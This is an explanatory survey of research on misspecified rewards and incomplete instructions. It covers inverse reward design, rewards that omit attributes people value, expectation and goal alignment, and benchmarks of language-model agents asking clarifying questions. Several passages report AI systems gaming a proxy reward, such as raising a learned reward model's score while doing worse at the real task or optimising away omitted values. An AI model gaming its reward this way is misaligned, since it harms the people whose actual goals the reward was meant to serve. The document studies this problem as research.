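The features φ(ξ) describe a path ξ, for example by how many cells of each terrain it crosses. The true reward gives these features the weights w*, and the designer wrote down the weights w̃. M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind, and π(w̃, M̃) is the behaviour that the written reward produces there. A larger β stands for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

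P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) P(w*)

To calculate this exactly, the machine would have to work out the behaviour that every other reward function would have produced, which takes too long. One of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on maps of dirt and grass, with a reward of −1 for each cell of dirt and −3 for each cell of grass. The robot is then used in a place with lava. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward for each cell of it is 0. A short route crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava, and a long route crosses eight cells of dirt. If the robot takes the reward literally, the short route earns −4 and the long one −8, so it drives through the lava.

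No path on the designer's maps crossed any lava. The designer would have been equally likely to write the same reward whatever the true weight of lava, so the robot can't infer that weight from the written 0. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and takes the weight of dirt as settled. The short route through the lava is then worth −24, −4 or 16, and the long route around it is worth −8 in every case. The short route's average is still −4, so a robot that maximises expected reward would drive through the lava despite knowing that it is uncertain about the weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the routes' worst cases, −24 and −8, and it takes the long route.

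In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when lava had no label and appeared only as unfamiliar sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the known types. The classifier could label lava as the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. Inference was also harder with inverse reward design, because it relied on behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already sorted. The robot's caution has a drawback too, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The researchers suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

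The results from the food-and-water game partly support the premise. More of the participants' reward functions were right in the easy layouts than in the hard ones, so it makes sense to interpret a reward function together with the conditions in which it works. But five of the 30 were wrong even in the easy layouts. The formula treats such mistakes as random, but rating states one at a time is a systematic mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work.

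### When the reward leaves out something that matters

Designers sometimes leave out something they know matters because they can't measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends posts to users. Four things matter equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

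Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and the other two amounts each start at 7, for a total of 16, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts attention evenly towards these two, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The machine's reward rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

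Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising a reward that omits some of the attributes a person cares about must eventually do harm, whichever attributes the designer includes. The conditions are, first, that more of any attribute is better for the person and that the attributes compete for limited resources. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Finally, the machine must optimise its fixed reward as far as possible, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The lower that attribute can fall, the worse the outcome, without limit.

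The theorem allows for a gain along the way, and in the example the change is at first an improvement. One remedy is for the machine to leave the omitted attributes as they are, although it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Another is for a person to keep revising the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and always gets a reward based on the attributes that matter most at that moment. A designer who can't measure community well-being may struggle to tell when it has become the most important of the four.

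Maier and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on stopping in time, because they think nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They therefore argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Optimisation error can help, because a machine that falls short of the best possible score may also stop before the turning point.

### Partial task models for language models

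Language model developers face the same problem with a much wider task, and they combine several partial descriptions of it. One is a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's judgements to score a language model's answers. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows that seemingly natural ways of simplifying a reward function often allow a machine to raise its score while doing worse at the real task. It concludes that learned rewards may be best used as training aids rather than as specifications.

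An automatic checker can do better if the task is narrow enough. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that a mathematician wants a proof of a given theorem to be valid, and a sound proof checker tests for exactly that. For that task, the reward matches the true objective. Software tests cover less, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input.

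Developers also describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from broad goals, including being useful to developers and users and preventing serious harm. These goals can conflict within a single request. Instructions from the company, developers and users can also conflict, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which ones apply. According to OpenAI, the Chain of Command also covers incomplete instructions, where a model acting on a user's behalf has to fill in the details and control side effects.

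A document like this is a very incomplete task model. It contains a good deal about which results are better than others, but not the probabilities of those results or a rule for weighing a small benefit now against a larger one later. The rest has to come from the language model's training, so part of the task model is in the trained network, where a reader of the document can't check it.

### Alignment as generalisation

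Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with a large collection of narrow requirements. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly the system does, a distribution D of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ),

where x is a situation drawn from D, and the probability is the chance that h violates a requirement drawn at random from the whole population of requirements.

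The thresholds prevent success on one requirement from making up for failure on another. Suppose developers train a car to imitate human drivers and judge it by its average error. Wide, empty roads are common and hazards are rare, so the car can improve its average by copying more closely how people drift within their lane, even if it gets worse at avoiding obstacles. If ordinary driving and hazards have separate thresholds, imitating people more closely than required does not improve the car's result, and the car still fails if it hits obstacles.

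Developers already hold back some examples from training to check that a system copes with new ones. Here they would hold back whole requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many requirements they need. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and a tester draws 120 new requirements and tries the system on 35 new situations for each. If the system exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of the requirements in the population, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120. This holds however large or complicated the system is. But the developers must finish the system before the tester draws the requirements, and if they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test.

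The paper also gives a training method that repeatedly trains a new model, with more weight on the requirements that previous models did badly on. The system then picks one of these models at random each time it is used. The average loss over this random choice meets every training requirement, though a particular model may not. The proof assumes that some single model could meet all the requirements by some margin, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for its weights. It doesn't show that the system will meet requirements left out of training, and the main question the paper leaves open is when it will.

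Both guarantees also depend on where the requirements come from. Testing a thousand near-copies of one requirement reveals little about the rest of the task. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements and search for missing ones, but that system might overlook the same things as the one being tested. If nobody thinks of lava when writing the delivery robot's requirements, the robot can pass all 120 tests and still drive into lava. Inverse reward design would at least leave the robot uncertain about lava.

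## When a user's goal rests on a mistaken picture of the task

The delivery robot's designer overlooked lava but was right about dirt and grass. People who give a machine instructions are often wrong about something more basic, such as what the machine can do or what its actions lead to. They pick a reward or goal that would produce the right behaviour if their picture of the task were correct, but the machine pursues it in a world that works differently from that picture.

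*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes this process step by step. It divides a task model into the reward function and everything else, which it calls the *domain*. The user believes the machine works in domain D^H, while the machine plans in domain D^R. The two domains have the same states and starting point, but their actions, transition probabilities and discount factors may differ.

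The user begins with an *expectation set*, the outcomes that the machine should reach or avoid. Each expectation limits how often the machine visits some group of states. For a robot that carries parcels to a kitchen, two expectations might be

x^π(kitchen) > 0 and x^π(flower bed) = 0,

where x^π(s), the *occupancy frequency*, measures how often the policy π visits the state s, with later visits counting for less. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't claim that people have such formulas in their heads, only that formulas like these can express what people want.

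The user then looks for a reward function. The user could list the expectations instead, but the list might be very long and would leave out anything the user thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the user thinks the machine might choose would meet all the expectations in D^H. It is *misspecified* if, in D^R, at least one optimal policy violates at least one expectation. The machine should look for an *expectation-aligned* policy, which meets all the expectations in D^R, or find out that none exists.

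False beliefs about the domain are only one cause of misspecified rewards. The user may also mispredict how the machine will plan, or misjudge whether a policy meets an expectation, which is easy to do when probabilities are involved.

### Two switches

Suppose a machine can press one of two switches. The right switch takes it to a safe state and the left switch to an unsafe one, and in either state it can do nothing more. The user wants the machine to end up in the safe state but mistakenly believes that the left switch leads there.

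Rewards are assigned to actions here, so the user chooses only two numbers, r_L for pressing the left switch and r_R for pressing the right. The user will accept a reward function only if r_L > r_R, because in D^H only the left switch leads to safety. (If the numbers were equal, the machine might press either.) The machine is certain to reach the safe state only if r_R > r_L, so no pair of numbers meets both conditions.

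This proves the paper's main theorem, that for some domains and expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. The machine could have reached the safe state, but the user would reject any reward function that led it there.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the idea of a "true" reward function no longer makes sense. For the user, r_L > r_R is the true one, since it leads to exactly the right behaviour in D^H. However, only the expectations carry over from one domain to the other, not the reward. According to the paper, this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one reward function that fits both the designer's environment and the real one.

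However, the example depends on the machine being unable to do anything in the end states, which leaves the user no way to attach a reward to being in them. If the user could, a reward of 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one would suit both domains. Inverse reward design might then find it, provided the machine knew what the user believed about the switches. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about rewarding means, such as pressing a particular switch, when the user may be wrong about what they lead to. Designers often do this, as with the cars that earned points for keeping to the middle of the lane. Rewarding outcomes is safer, but the user still has to think of them, and few people would penalise a state that they believe the machine can't reach.

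### Asking only when necessary

Given D^H, D^R and the stated reward, a machine can infer what the user may have expected. Mechergui and Sreedharan give a method for users who want the machine to reach some states and never enter others. The method assumes that the user plans perfectly in D^H. Every optimal policy in D^H must then meet the user's expectations, or the user would have chosen a different reward. So each of these policies visits every state the user wants reached and none the user wants avoided.

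The machine can therefore list the states that every optimal policy in D^H visits (the "reach" list) and the states that none of them visits (the "avoid" list). Together, the lists include everything the user cares about, along with many states the user doesn't. Picking out the states with high and low rewards would be simpler but less reliable. As Booth and colleagues found, people also put their ideas about strategy into a reward function, and they may ignore states they consider certain or impossible.

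To compile the lists, the machine solves *linear programs*, problems that maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. Planning in an MDP can take this form, with the occupancy frequencies x(s, a) as the unknowns:

maximise Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σ_a x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) T(s | s′, a′) for every state s.

Here δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The constraint makes the visits to each state equal the discounted arrivals from other states, plus one for the starting state.

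To test a state for the avoid list, the machine fixes the total reward at its optimum in D^H and adds a bonus for visiting that state. If the solution still never visits it, no optimal policy does. To test a state for the reach list, the machine again fixes the total reward at that optimum, but forbids visits to the state. If the program then has no solution, every optimal policy must pass through it.

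Another program uses D^R to look for a policy that visits every state on the reach list and none on the avoid list. If none exists, it minimizes the total shortfall. (The paper's formula requires only that visits and shortfall add up to at least zero, which they always do, so a working version needs a small positive minimum.) If the shortfall is zero, the machine acts without asking the user anything. Otherwise it asks about the states where it falls short, in the form "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s?" It makes the requirement binding if the user says yes and removes it if the user says no. The machine repeats this until it finds a policy, the binding requirements rule out every policy, or it has nothing left to ask.

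Suppose a user rewards the parcel robot for getting from the front door to the kitchen quickly, and thinks the hall is open. In the user's model, every optimal policy goes through the hall and none crosses the lawn. But builders have blocked the hall, so the robot can't reach the kitchen by going through the hall and staying off the lawn. It asks the user whether it has to do each of these. If the answer to both is no, it crosses the lawn. If the user has just sown grass there and says the robot must stay off it, the robot learns that no acceptable route exists and can say so instead of ruining the lawn.

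The method is cautious, so the user doesn't benefit from what the robot knows about better routes. If the hall is open and the robot knows of a quicker way through a side door, it will still use the hall and won't mention the door. The hall is on the reach list, the robot can satisfy that list, and the program for D^R contains no reward for speed. The method also treats D^R as correct. If the builders have left and the robot hasn't noticed, the user can answer yes or no about the lawn but can't tell the robot that the hall is open again.

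Real users don't plan perfectly, and the paper's appendix extends the method to users who may settle for a policy that is good enough. The reach list then includes every state that at least one such policy visits, and the avoid list includes every state that at least one avoids. Both lists grow, many states appear on both, and the robot is likely to have more to ask about.

### Results on small grids

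Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. In every case the simulated user was wrong about something. In Walkway the user didn't know about a moving walkway, in Obstacles they were wrong about the obstacles, and in Four Rooms they might think that the robot couldn't use certain doors. These are the averages for the largest grid of each kind:

| Grid world | Size | Questions asked by the method | Expectations violated by the baseline |
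|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

In the Obstacles grid, the method asked about one question for every ten cells. The slowest case, Four Rooms, took just under four minutes.

The baseline in the last column is a simplified version of inverse reward design. Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped the inference that makes the original slow. They gave the baseline a high reward for every state on the reach list and a negative reward for every state on the avoid list. It couldn't ask questions, and it lacked the worst-case comparison that kept Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot out of the lava. The experiment therefore shows that a machine with these lists does better if it can ask about them, but it doesn't show how full inverse reward design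 would have done.

The new method violated no expectations, but this follows from its assumptions. The machine had the exact D^H, and the simulated user answered every question from the true list of states to reach and avoid. With a real user, the machine would have to estimate D^H. Mechergui and Sreedharan point to existing research on learning what people believe about a domain, but any errors in that learning would carry over into the lists.

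They also tested *minimax-regret querying*, an earlier method that asks the user questions, under conditions where it had to treat every feature of the world as one the user might care about. It solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit because it first has to calculate a set of policies that grows exponentially.

### Learning from a plan that cannot work

Users sometimes explain how they would do a task, and the explanation can be useful even if the machine cannot follow it. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study this in a simpler setting, where each action has only one possible outcome and the user states a goal instead of a reward. They first presented the idea in a 2023 workshop paper.

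In one example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea and gives it a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot ignores the plan and just makes tea, it will use the nearest leaves, which are the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard.

The robot can instead simulate the plan in the user's model and list everything that would be true at the end. The list would include that the tea is made, that the leaves are good, that the robot has used the ladder, and that the ladder is standing by the cupboard. If the plan would have satisfied the user, the true goal is some part of this list. If the robot can bring about the whole list in some other way, it doesn't need to ask the user which part is the goal.

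This robot can't, because it can't use the ladder. To decide what to ask, it estimates the probability that each fact f on the list belongs to the true goal G*:

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp( −β |C(π^H) − C(π*_f)| )

C(π^H) is the number of steps in the user's plan, and C(π*_f) is the number of steps in the shortest plan that, according to the user's model, achieves both the stated goal and f. A larger β means a more rational user. A fact is likely to belong to the goal if wanting it would explain the length of the user's plan.

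Suppose the user's plan has eight steps, while making tea from the poor leaves would take four. If the user wants good leaves, the shortest plan in their model also has eight steps, so the difference between the two plans is zero. If they only want the kettle to be warm afterwards, four steps are enough, so the difference is four. With β = 1, the second explanation gets about one fifty-fifth of the weight of the first. A goal of using the ladder would explain the long plan as well as a goal of getting good leaves, so the robot has to ask about it. The robot prioritizes questions likely to settle whether it can achieve the goal. In ten runs of the tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average and at most eight, which is a lot for such a simple task.

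Mechergui and Sreedharan expect a single question such as "are you sure that's all you want?" to fail, though it would save time. The user wouldn't think to say that the tea should contain water, because they can't imagine tea without it. But they could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea made without water.

The robot needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, because it could achieve everything that the user's plan would have achieved. Among the other 12, it asked about roughly nine out of ten of the facts it could have asked about in five block-stacking problems, and 29 out of 55 in one planetary rover problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan created the simulated users' beliefs by deleting some of the conditions that actions require and some of the facts that actions undo, so these users all overestimated what the robot could do. A user who underestimates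 the robot might leave out a wish that seems out of reach, and the plan would not include it.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models a version of this problem in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. The models asked no questions unless told to, and asking helped only in some domains.

### Subgoals that seem unavoidable

Users may leave a wish unstated because its fulfilment seems inevitable, just as someone asking for tea doesn't mention water. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) look for such wishes when the user gives only a destination. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they would like to see. They don't mention this because every route they can imagine goes that way. The machine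 guide plans a metro journey that gets the tourist to the museum but skips the walk they were looking forward to.

A *bottleneck state* is one that every path from the start to the goal passes through. For the tourist, the river crossing and the city centre are both bottlenecks. An *implicit subgoal* is a bottleneck in the user's model that the user also wants to visit. The user doesn't need to mention it as long as it is also a bottleneck in the machine's model.

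The machine needs a set of candidate models of what the user believes. This set can be infinite, because whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many cases to check. But almost any state is a bottleneck in some conceivable model, so including every model would make the method useless. The machine must start with a fairly good estimate of what the user might believe.

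To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the machine penalises visits to it by more than the goal is worth. If the best plan still has a positive value, it must reach the goal without visiting that state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The machine collects the bottlenecks from all the candidate models and works out which of them it can visit together on the way to the goal. If it can visit them all, it does so without asking the user anything.

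Otherwise it has to choose its questions, and Tulli and colleagues treat this choice as a decision problem in its own right. Let B be the bottlenecks that the machine hasn't asked about and K the subgoals that the user has confirmed. The expected cost of asking about a state s is

Q((B, K), s) = C(s) + P(s ∈ I) V(B∖{s}, K∪{s}) + P(s ∉ I) V(B∖{s}, K),

where I is the set of implicit subgoals, C(s) is the cost of the question, and V is the expected cost of all later questions if the machine chooses them as well as possible. V is zero once the machine can visit everything in B and K, because it can then stop asking and go. It is also zero once the machine knows that it can't satisfy K, because no further question would help.

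Tulli and colleagues prove that the machine should first ask about the bottlenecks it can't reach at all. If the user wants one of them, no plan will be satisfactory and the machine can stop asking. If not, the question was still necessary, because the machine couldn't guarantee a satisfactory plan without the answer. Suppose the bridge is closed but the metro stops in the city centre. The guide asks only about the bridge. If the tourist doesn't mind missing it, the guide plans a route through the centre without asking whether the tourist wants to go there. A tourist with no interest in the centre makes an unnecessary detour, because the method gives far more weight to avoiding questions than to shortening routes.

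Tulli and colleagues treat yes and no as equally likely answers, but the best order of questions can change with other odds. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user wants to visit a place the machine can't reach, and a 99% chance that they want to visit each of two others, which it can reach separately but not together. Starting with the unreachable place takes about three questions on average, while starting with the other two takes about two.

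In the version published in 2026, Tulli and colleagues compare the method with a robot that asks about every bottleneck. On an 8-by-8 maze with 20 candidate user models, the robot using their method asked an average of 3.2 questions, while the other asked 11.6. On an 8-by-8 grid divided into four rooms, both asked 3.2. For the 4-by-4 version of the four rooms, the paper reports that questions fell from 3.7 to 2.0 but lists the reduction as 0%, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Narrowing down the possible questions took over five minutes on the 8-by-8 grids, even though they are small.

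Simulated users supplied the answers in these tests, but the 2026 version also includes a study with 54 people. Each person compared a robot that asked about every possible location or action with one that asked a single question, and said which they would buy. In one scenario the robot guided them to a museum, and in the other it made coffee in an office. Thirty-seven people (68.5%) chose the robot that asked one question. The preference was slightly stronger in the museum scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions, than in the office, where it asked five. The study did not measure whether the robot they chose found out what they wanted.

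People's answers are more worrying for the method. Tulli and colleagues scored them against the robot's best plan, and only 68% matched. On questions about loading the coffee beans, at least 96% of the answers failed to match. The researchers take this as confirmation that people's expectations differ from the robot's best plan. But the method also assumes that people can say correctly whether a state is one of their subgoals, and a mistaken picture of the task can distort that answer too. A tourist who thinks the bridge is the only way to the museum may well say yes when the guide asks whether they need to cross it, even if they don't care about the bridge. The guide would then wrongly conclude that it can't give the tourist what they want. It would do better to ask, as the tea-making robot might, whether the tourist would mind getting to the museum without crossing the bridge, because that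 question reveals another way to get there.

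## How language-model agents handle incomplete instructions

Users usually send an AI assistant a short request based on an incomplete model of the task. Someone who asks for "a hotel near the conference" may have a price in mind but not mention it, may not have thought about cancellation, and may not know that the conference takes place on two sites. Many assistants now work as *agents*, meaning the language model can also act, for instance by editing files or booking rooms. A wrong guess may then do harm before the user sees it.

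### What a question is worth

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Doing the right task is worth 10 to the user, doing the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the user's time and annoyance. Guessing the more likely meaning yields 7 on average, while asking yields 10 − 1 = 9. If the more likely meaning has probability p, guessing yields 10p on average, so guessing is better than asking once p exceeds 0.9.

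The threshold for asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. If doing the wrong task, such as deleting the wrong files, had a value of −90, asking would be better than guessing until p reached 0.99. The threshold also depends on how reliable the user's answer is. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, acting on it is worth 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for asking the question, which is no better than guessing.

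*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question may also be useful only because it improves the next one. For example, asking who a present is for doesn't settle what to buy, but the answer helps the agent choose what to ask next.

### The intended task as a hidden state

A conversation involves a series of such decisions, so *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) models it as a POMDP. The hidden state contains the task the user intends, which stays fixed, and the user's current intent, meaning how much of that task they have worked out or revealed so far. The agent observes only the conversation. At each turn it either sends another message, such as a question, or commits to a task and ends the conversation. The user's replies give the agent information about the hidden state, as the traffic report did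 for the car.

Most benchmarks give complete instructions because their makers want to know whether a model can do the task. Dai and colleagues made the instructions incomplete in three benchmarks, which covered online shopping, professional work and command-line computing. A language model rewrote each task as an opening message at three levels of vagueness. In a task involving a toy excavator, the vaguest message was "I need something to keep him busy", while the most concrete described a small child who loves construction vehicles. Another language model, which had access to the complete task, played the user and revealed more of the task as the conversation went on.

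To measure the agent's beliefs about the task, the researchers mixed the right task with 14 similar ones. The similar ones were other products from an Amazon search, or versions of a work task with a different client, price or deadline. After every turn, the agent ranked all 15 in a separate conversation, so that seeing the list couldn't influence what it asked.

*Task recovery* is about where the right task stands in this ranking when the agent commits. The simplest measure is how often it comes first, which would happen 6.7% of the time by chance. A finer one is the normalised rank,

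r = 1 − (rank − 1)/14,

which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. The *commit reward*, 1.5r − 0.02T, also subtracts a little for each of the T turns. Moving the right task up one place is worth about 0.107, so another turn pays if it gains a fifth of a place on average. Questions are therefore much cheaper here than in the example above.

*Uncertainty resolution* is about how the agent's beliefs change along the way. If b(c) is the probability the agent gives to candidate c, its normalised entropy is

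H = −Σ_c b(c) log b(c) / log 15,

which is 1 when all the candidates seem equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. The information gain is the fall in H between the start and the commitment. An agent can also become certain of the wrong task, so Dai and colleagues separate agents that are confidently wrong from those that are wrong but still uncertain.

These are the results for the vaguest requests:

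| Domain | Right task ranked first, average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 53.9% (Qwen3.5-35B) |
| Professional work | 27.6% | 40.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Command-line computing | 32.2% | 61.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Longer conversations alone were not enough for a model to find the right task reliably. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average and Qwen3.5-9B after six to eight, but Qwen3.5-9B found the right task only slightly more often. Reinforcement learning on the shopping tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 15% to 24% and cut the share of conversations in which it ended up confidently wrong from 53% to 19%.

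Fifty people also took the assistant's role, with five products and the most concrete requests. They ranked the right product first 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, their median accuracy roughly doubled, to 49.5%, which suggests that their weakness was in asking questions rather than interpreting answers. But people's average commit reward, 0.64, was lower than that of all 14 models. The comparison also covers only five products, and most models found the dog treats nearly every time and the travel mug never.

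### How often agents ask, and how much it helps

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how well programming agents can make up for missing instructions by asking questions. They had a language model shorten 500 real software issues into vague summaries, and gave the full text to a simulated user whom the agent could question. When the prompt required the agent to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

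The agents were much worse at deciding whether to ask. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the vague issues and asked needlessly about 8% of the complete ones. Strongly encouraging it to ask cut these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, while Llama 3.1, when encouraged, asked about more than 90% of each kind of issue.

Later models had similar trouble with harder gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave each task three to five gaps that an agent can't close by searching or guessing, such as the undefined word "quick" in a database query about "quick pit stops". With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86%. When the models had to decide what to ask, those figures fell to 39% and 5%. The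 test is strict because an agent must close every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of closing each of four gaps would pass only about 13% of the time.

An agent can't simply ask everything at the start, because many gaps come to light only during the work. Opus's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 11% when it could read the task description and nothing else. Waiting has a price too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a limit on the value of information (VOI) that arrives at time t:

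VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. In the example with two meanings, the answer is worth 3 at the start, because it raises the expected payoff from 7 to 10. Once C exceeds two thirds, a question that costs 1 can no longer pay for itself.

Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of timing by supplying the missing information at set points. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded 40% of the time in at least one of three attempts. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they achieved with complete instructions. Learning it at 30% of the way gave only 50%, and at 70% it made no difference. Other information kept its value for longer. On a coding benchmark, agents that learned a missing rule 90% of the way through still succeeded more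 often than those that never learned it, 68% against 56%. (The researchers state in their abstract that clarification of any kind after the midpoint is worse than none, but this figure contradicts it.)

In sessions where the models could choose when to ask a question, GPT-5.2 asked one in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is too late to ask about a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives a run that asks for clarification the average result of three runs with complete instructions. These results suggest that this method gives too much credit to agents that ask late.

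An agent can also state an assumption and carry on, which is less demanding than asking and leaves the user free to object. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, counts stating an assumption separately from asking a question and from showing no sign of noticing the gap in the instructions.

### Guessing what the user left out

Agents often guess missing requirements correctly, but not reliably. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of assistant, including a travel adviser, and left different ones out of the prompt. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements (71%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations (23%), such as warning about the weather.

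A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. After an update, performance was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% on an unstated requirement as on a stated one. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because the models followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew.

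The simulated users in *Ambig-SWE* knew the whole task, so an agent could get the missing details by asking the right questions. Real users often can't supply them. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that came up later from the project itself.

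In the main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The agent can discover this by reading the logs, but not by asking the owner what they want, because the owner doesn't know it.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks, each with five requirements, and the opening instruction covers at most two of them. Eight leading models met all five requirements in 61–83% of tasks when given the complete specification, but in only 3–28% when given the partial instruction. After each failed attempt, a simulated user described what had gone wrong, such as a double charge, and by the fourth attempt the success rates were 23–63%. Agents often fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind it.

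Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt with a prompt to treat the instruction as evidence than with a prompt to treat it as complete. Making agents write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, because the agents tended to stop exploring early and then carry out an incomplete plan.

### Misreading the task or executing it badly

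An agent can score low because it misread the task or because it understood the task and did it badly. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on only 11% of Liu and colleagues' tasks when given partial instructions, but it also failed 36% of them when given the complete specification. Incomplete instructions therefore account for about 53 points of its 89% failure rate.

The boundary between failures of understanding and failures of execution is not always clear. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and judged that 72 came from mishandling evidence about the requirements. In 21 runs, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. Those runs could count as either kind of failure.

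Two comparisons show that getting missing information and doing the task are separate skills. All 14 models that Dai and colleagues tested did well on the shopping benchmark when the request was complete, scoring between 81% and 88%, but their average normalised rank for vague requests ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, so better questions would help most of them. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from their questions, yet Sonnet solved 40% of the issues and Haiku 27%, so Haiku needs to improve at programming.

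### How far simulated users stand in for real ones

In most of these experiments, a language model plays the user. Dai and colleagues compared their simulated user with people who described something they had bought. On average, the three assistants ranked the right product first 41% of the time with real users and 42% with simulated ones. However, these people already knew what they wanted, and nobody has checked the simulator on the vaguest requests, which produced the main results. The scores also depend on the simulator's design. All three assistants earned a higher commit reward when the researchers removed the part that makes the simulated user's intent develop gradually.

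In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same agent. The agent succeeded 64% of the time with people and up to 78% with simulators. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at the start and complained less. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

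Simulated users don't always make a task easier for an agent than real users do. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks where an agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39% of American participants. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, it succeeded with 31%. Part of the second gap may be chance, because each task's apparent difficulty was based on only five simulated runs. The simulator's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points).

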